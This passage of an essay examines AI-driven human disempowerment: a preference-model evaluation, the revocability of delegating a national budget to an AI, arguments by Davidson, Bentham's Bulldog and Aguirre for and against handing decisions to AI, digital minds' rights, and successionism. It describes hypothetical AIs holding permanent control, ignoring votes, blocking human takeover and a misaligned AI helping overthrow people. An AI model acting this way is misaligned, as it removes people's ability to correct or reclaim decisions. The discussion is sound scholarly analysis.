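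Suppose 40% of the possible answers to a message are disempowering. A preference model that avoided them whenever it could would choose one only if every available answer was disempowering, which would happen about 2.6% of the time with four answers. A preference model that ignored disempowerment would choose a disempowering answer 40% of the time, regardless of the number of answers.

Anthropic's preference model behaved much more like the second. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. This is better than users' thumbs ratings suggested, since the model did not strongly favour such answers, but training an assistant to score well on it would do little to discourage them. A nearly unchanged average could also hide opposite effects. For instance, the model might give low scores to answers that support delusions and high scores to ready-made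 moral verdicts.

The grading is also open to dispute. When a user left a value judgment to Claude, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while refusing, asking for consent or turning the user back to her own values did not. Yet a direct answer is sometimes the less disempowering response. A user who asks whether it was wrong to read her daughter's diary may learn more from a clear opinion with reasons than from a question about how she feels. The standard in the new Model Spec, whether the assistant supports the user's own reflection, is better here because a direct answer can meet it.

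### Empowered in a country she cannot change

The definition in *Who's in Charge?* covers some parts of the agency criterion much better than others. Its second part, on value judgments, is close to the requirement that people be able to revise their purposes without pressure from others. Its third part, on whether people's actions express what they care about, covers one element of personal agency.

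But the researchers deliberately left out whether the world responds to what people do. They wanted a measure that would work for a prisoner as well as a millionaire, so they asked whether people understand their situation and act on their own values within it. A resident of the well-kept country might know that the system ignores votes, wish it didn't, and write an honest letter of complaint every week. Her beliefs are accurate, her values are her own, and her actions fit them, so by this definition she is not disempowered at all, even though she has no causal relevance beyond her household.

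The researchers acknowledge this limit and describe humanity's gradual loss of influence over the economy and culture as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment. They do suggest that small cases are connected to larger ones, since someone who repeatedly acts on distorted beliefs or borrowed values may end up with a job, a partner and friends that suit the distortions, and may take years to notice. Testing this would require following the same people for a long time, but the study looked at each conversation separately. It also did not measure whether people can still think of things the assistant did not suggest.

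### Skills people may not miss

The definition also concerns outcomes rather than abilities, so losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on it. The researchers give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting satellite navigation but can still go where she wants.

This is sensible for most skills, but it overlooks the kind of dependence that makes an off switch hard to use. Someone who can get home only with satellite navigation is fine until it fails. Similarly, suppose an assistant always wrote a user's messages for her and expressed her feelings accurately. She would not be situationally disempowered on any given day, even if after five years she could no longer write one herself. If the company then raised its prices or changed how the assistant behaved, she would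 find it hard to leave.

Experiments can detect such a loss by taking the assistant away, as the studies of creativity after AI use did. But those studies used brief creative tasks, so they do not show how years of daily help affect moral judgment or the ability to handle a quarrel.

A trial aimed at those abilities could randomly assign people one of two assistants for six months. One would write difficult messages on request, while the other would first ask what the user wanted to say and then help them say it. Afterwards, everyone would write a reply in an invented dispute without help and explain it. Raters who did not know which assistant each person had used would compare the replies and explanations. A third group with no assistant would show whether either assistant had left people worse off.

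The trial should also record whether people choose to use the assistant once they have access to it again, and why. Someone who can write a good reply alone but prefers not to has delegated a chore. If she can no longer tell a good reply from a bad one, she also can't check whether the assistant still serves her.

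## Would it be wrong to hand decisions to an AI wiser than people?

Someone may let an AI assistant write a difficult letter because it writes a kinder one than she would. Similarly, if an AI system came to make better decisions than people about taxes, wars and hospitals, leaving those decisions to people would mean accepting worse ones. On this view, a handover, the transfer of consequential decisions from people to AI systems, might be right.

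### The case for a handover

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson calls people selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do much better on every count. He expects future observers to see human decision-making roughly as adults today would see a ten-year-old in charge of big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, so he thinks refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a "grave mistake".

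Human control of AI may also be less valuable than it sounds. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the people who end up controlling AI may be neither wise nor moral, and could be sadistic or psychopathic. It cites factory farming as evidence that humanity is bad at avoiding needless large-scale harm. A commenter calls control a proxy goal and asks why it would still matter if people and animals could flourish without it.

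The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives a much fuller argument in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, and expects AI to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, the blogger argues, but developers can build AI with moral aims. Past societies practised slavery, torture or conquest with a clear conscience, and it would be suspicious if the present one were the first to make no serious moral error.

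By the post's guess, a future that people continue to run would have less than a tenth of the value of one run as a fair compromise between reasonable moral views. Its second guess is that, if there are moral facts that define a best future, the compromise would have less than a tenth of that future's value. If both guesses are right and such facts exist, people who stayed in charge would forgo more than 99% of what the future could be worth.

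Bentham's Bulldog would not hand decisions to today's AI systems, and argues that people should first have strong evidence that an AI has no hidden aims, is good at philosophy, and will keep revising its values for good reasons. The AI should also have stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions it would make, and a record of success with smaller ones, such as running a company. None of these six conditions requires that people be able to take the decisions back.

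### Advice or authority?

About 60 million people die every year. If an AI that ran medicine and public health could prevent one death in twenty, refusing its help would lead to 3 million preventable deaths a year. But the AI could save many of those people as an adviser, so the case for giving it authority depends on how much worse people's decisions would be than the AI's after they heard its advice.

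Suppose an AI recommends the right treatment for 950 of 1,000 patients. A doctor overrides it 60 times, correcting 20 of its mistakes but replacing 40 good recommendations with bad ones. Now only 930 patients get the right treatment, 20 fewer than if she had followed the AI every time. A better doctor might correct 30 mistakes and introduce 10, which would raise the total to 970. But if the AI were right for 999 patients, even the best doctor could help only one by overriding it.

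The case for giving AI authority becomes stronger as AI improves, at least where everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. But people disagree about how much of a budget should go to pensions or schools, and no later test can show who was right.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that advice would be enough, because people often ignore experts on moral questions. If a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering was a serious problem, most probably wouldn't care much. A commenter on Davidson's post asks why political leaders so often listen to bad advisers today. These are good reasons to expect people to ignore some of an AI's good advice, but they don't show that people would be wrong whenever they rejected its advice.

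In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI should remain a tool. He would stop developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but allow many systems that lack at least one of these. People would make the key decisions. If a tool acted on its own, its makers would have to state and justify the probability that it would exceed its limits. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, but he admits that some cures would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost".

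He also argues that people can wait until a more powerful system is safe and still enjoy most of its benefits, whereas a hasty mistake could be irreversible. The huge stakes that Bentham's Bulldog describes strengthen this point. If nearly all the value lies in distant parts of space, a fifty-year delay loses very little of it. The delay mostly harms people alive now, and tools could save some of them.

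Waiting to hand decisions to AI works only if everyone waits. Aguirre relies on international limits on computing power and expects these to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. Bentham's Bulldog has the opposite worry, that efforts to prevent an early handover could permanently prevent a good one. Still, their positions are closer than their essays' titles suggest, because Aguirre accepts that humanity may one day decide that machines would run the world better, provided it does so with deep scientific understanding and after a worldwide discussion.

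### One budget, three kinds of delegation

How certain people need to be before handing decisions to an AI depends on whether they could undo the handover. This would apply, for example, to a country that let an AI write and carry out its annual budget of 200 billion.

At first, parliament can withdraw the delegation. It renews the AI's mandate every year, and 300 officials stay in practice by running the budget of one region themselves. They could take over the rest within six months, and last year's budget could continue for a year in the meantime. Governments already delegate in this way. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, and the law that followed let the Treasury give the Bank orders in extreme circumstances.

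Twenty-five years later, the country can revoke the delegation in law but not in practice. The law is the same and members of parliament still vote every year, but the officials have retired and nobody can follow the AI's millions of small adjustments. A human treasury would need three years to take over, and pensions would stop within a month of switching the AI off. Aguirre expects ordinary delegation to end this way. The AI keeps giving good advice until its supposed boss does little more than click "yes, go ahead". By then, he thinks, people could no more turn off such systems than they could turn off oil companies or capitalism.

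Finally, parliament makes the transfer permanent. It gives the AI control of the treasury and the means to defend that control, and tells the AI to ignore any later vote on the transfer.

Taking the budget back would require four things:

| Requirement | Withdrawable delegation | Revocable only on paper | Permanent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Officials can recognise a bad budget | Nobody can tell a bad budget from a good one | People may see the fault but cannot correct it |
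| Time | Takeover needs six months, and a year is available | Takeover needs three years, and a month is available | No amount of time is enough |
| An alternative | 300 officials who do the work in one region | Nobody who has ever done the work | The AI can block any rival |
| Power to act | The ministry controls payments | Parliament can vote, but only the AI can make payments | None |

Revocation fails if any of these four is missing. Even if each independently had a 90% chance of being in place when the country needed it, there would be only about a 66% chance of having all four.

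Keeping the 300 officials in place at 100,000 a year each costs 30 million, or 0.015% of the budget. If their region accounts for a tenth of all spending and they run it 5% less efficiently than the AI would, the country loses another 1 billion a year. Parents there could fairly complain about worse schools. If the government gave in to them and later stopped paying the idle officials, it would lose its ability to revoke the delegation without ever having decided to give up that ability.

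Aguirre doubts that people could ever control a superintelligent AI. He compares them to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern would be too slow and simple for that requirement to mean anything. If he is right, people who handed decisions to such an AI would have only a formal right to take them back, even on the first day. The comparison is too strong for an AI that manages a budget, because people, unlike a fern, can notice that their pensions haven't arrived. But people who judge an AI only by its results can correct only the mistakes that show up while they still have the power to act.

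### Wiser by whose standard?

An AI has to be aligned to someone or something. In a reply to Davidson, Jan Kulveit considers an AI that works for the United States government and has no technical failures. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may still end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the AI should pursue whatever is objectively morally best or, if nothing is, a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection. If half of them would end up with one moral theory, 30% with another and 20% with a third, the AI would decide like a parliament with seats in those proportions. Once surveys of philosophers and other tests had shown that the AI was good at philosophy, people would ask it whether its moral conclusions were objectively true.

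These tests are weakest where the AI would be most useful. Philosophers can assess an argument they can follow, but a superintelligent AI might reach a shocking conclusion through reasoning nobody could check. People would then find it hard to tell a discovery from a subtle mistake. They can learn whether an AI is a good doctor by seeing whether its patients recover, but no similar result would show that it was right about the value of future lives.

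A small mistake could also matter a great deal. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* describes an AI that understands human values thoroughly but receives an instruction that mistakenly says "approve" instead of "disapprove". Such an AI could do more harm than one with a random goal. OpenAI once accidentally caused a similar reversal while fine-tuning its early model GPT-2. According to the post, developers would probably catch such an obvious error before release, but subtler ones could survive. Such an error might spoil one year's budget under the withdrawable delegation, but every later budget if the transfer were permanent.

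In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different target, humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody knows how to specify it. People's idea of a good life also changes as technology creates new possibilities. An AI that served this target would therefore have to keep improving its understanding of what the target is, and never put its own control first.

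People might also still want to run their own affairs after that reflection, and an AI that served their wishes would then give the decisions back. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that AIs with better moral judgment than people would recognise if it was wrong to exclude people from decisions. This is reassuring only if the AIs are as wise as people hoped. If they aren't, people may have no way to get the decisions back.

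### May people give up their agency?

Suppose 80% of a country's citizens, well informed and under no pressure, vote to hand its decisions permanently to a wiser AI. Mill's *On Liberty* supports them less than it first seems to. It defends people's right to make choices that others think foolish, but it makes an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery, and holds that the law should not enforce the sale. Mill argues that we respect a person's choices out of respect for his liberty, and this choice ends his liberty for good, so he cannot claim to be "free not to be free".

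Mill accepts that ordinary life requires people to agree to many limits on their freedom. Delegating decisions to an AI with the right to take them back is one of these limits, but handing them over permanently is more like the slave contract. The comparison is imperfect, because a slave-owner uses people for his own benefit and controls their whole lives. The AI might serve the citizens well and take away only their political freedom, leaving them free in their private lives. Some philosophers also reject Mill's exception for slave contracts. Nozick expected people to refuse the experience machine, but he thought that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery.

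Even on Nozick's view, people may give up only what belongs to them, but the vote would also bind the 20% who opposed it and everyone born afterwards. In 1689, the English Parliament submitted itself, its heirs and their posterity to William and Mary "for ever". Thomas Paine objected in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no generation has the right to bind later ones. Later parliaments did change how Britain was governed, because an old statute could not stop them, but an AI that controlled the treasury could block such changes.

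Bentham's Bulldog compares handing decisions to AI with people leaving the future to their descendants, which is already accepted. People don't try to lock in their grandchildren's values, even though they know their grandchildren will disagree with them, so a change in values is not in itself an objection to a handover. But a permanent handover to AI would also take decisions away from those grandchildren, who would otherwise take over as they grew up.

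The post also argues that either people will lock in today's values, which would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs, or values will drift until they seem alien. If drift is inevitable, it says, it is better for wise AIs to guide it than for whichever values spread most efficiently to win. The worry about unguided drift is reasonable, but people could guide the change without handing decisions to AI. They could revise their values for reasons they can examine, with AI helping them to find and test those reasons.

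Another of the post's arguments appeals to what people would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink poison by mistake has a reason to stop, even though she now wants the drink. In a similar case from Mill, a man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide. By this reasoning, an AI would be justified in briefly blocking a nuclear missile launch based on a false alarm, but not in taking permanent control of the budget because it predicted that citizens would eventually share its priorities.

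### Whose agency counts?

If an AI had to avoid reducing anybody's influence, it could not help people remove a dictator, because he would lose nearly all of his. The agency criterion is more plausible if it protects abilities that everyone can have at the same time, such as taking part in choosing a government. It would then not protect a dictator's power to stop others from choosing. Heitzig and Potham's measure is already a step in this direction, because it gives the most weight to the people with the least power.

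A supporter of handover can ask why an AI that could free 20 million people from a dictator tomorrow should leave them to free themselves. If it could free them without a war, the case for acting would be very strong. But the AI could restore elections and then withdraw, and the dictator's cruelty would not justify its keeping power afterwards.

AI systems may also have moral claims of their own. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and cites a rough estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If humans kept all the power, they would exclude almost all sentient beings from decisions and might neglect suffering on a vast scale. The post suggests giving AIs political rights, so that they would eventually make nearly all decisions because of their numbers, without seizing power.

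This proposal is difficult because digital minds can be copied. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters and a million digital ones, and the number of digital voters doubles every month. After six months there are 64 million digital voters, enough to outvote all the humans. Whoever could afford the most copies could decide elections, even if the copied mind was foolish.

Digital minds could have rights without each copy having a vote. Bentham's Bulldog points out that few people think it wrong to deny children the vote. A law could likewise forbid cruelty to digital minds and give them advocates. But children grow up and get the vote, while digital minds might already be wiser than the people protecting them. Anyone who objects to a benevolent AI ruling people should also be uneasy about people permanently ruling such minds, however kindly.

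How much the number of digital minds matters depends partly on whether they will exist anyway. On some views in population ethics, failing to create a happy being is no loss to anyone, so leaving the galaxy empty wrongs nobody. On those views, most of the benefit the post expects from a handover disappears. But if people do create digital minds, those minds' suffering counts on almost any view that grants they can suffer.

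Treating AIs well might also protect people. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI with modest wishes, such as a little computing power for its own use. People would probably be glad to grant this in return for the AI's honesty. But if the AI did not trust them to grant it, it might conclude that its best option was to help overthrow them.

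Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which people control the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Bales uses almost the same arrangement as an example of disenfranchisement. Many people might accept the compromise, since they have no plans for distant stars. But once the AIs held nearly all the resources, little besides good will would keep them to the agreement.

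### Successors

Successionists go further and hold that humans need not remain in charge, because AI could be humanity's rightful heir. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Some successionists would accept human extinction as part of the transition. They reason that what matters is the quality of minds and lives, and that preferring one's own species is a prejudice.

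One reply is that an AI can be more capable than people without being more valuable. An AI with no experiences could fill the galaxy with machines and science that nobody was there to enjoy. A careful successionist would therefore need strong evidence that the successor was conscious and that its life was good, and researchers have no agreed test for either.

Even a conscious and happier successor would not be entitled to take humanity's place. A cheerful family may not take over a gloomy neighbour's house just because they would enjoy it more. Likewise, people may defend their lives and projects without first proving that these are the best in the universe. This argument is strongest against replacing people who already exist, and weaker against a slow transition in which people freely choose to have fewer children and AI systems inherit what they leave behind.

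*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why the view might spread. AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and people can relieve the tension by seeing humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This should make successionists suspicious of their own motives, especially if they profit from building AI. But it doesn't show they are wrong, because wishful thinking could just as easily explain a belief that people will always stay in charge.

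Successionists also have to explain who may decide to build a successor. A few companies and governments could do it without asking the billions of people it would displace. A successionist might answer that evolution has always replaced one species with another without anyone's consent. Unlike evolution, though, building AI is a choice, and the people who make it can reasonably be expected to justify it to everyone affected.
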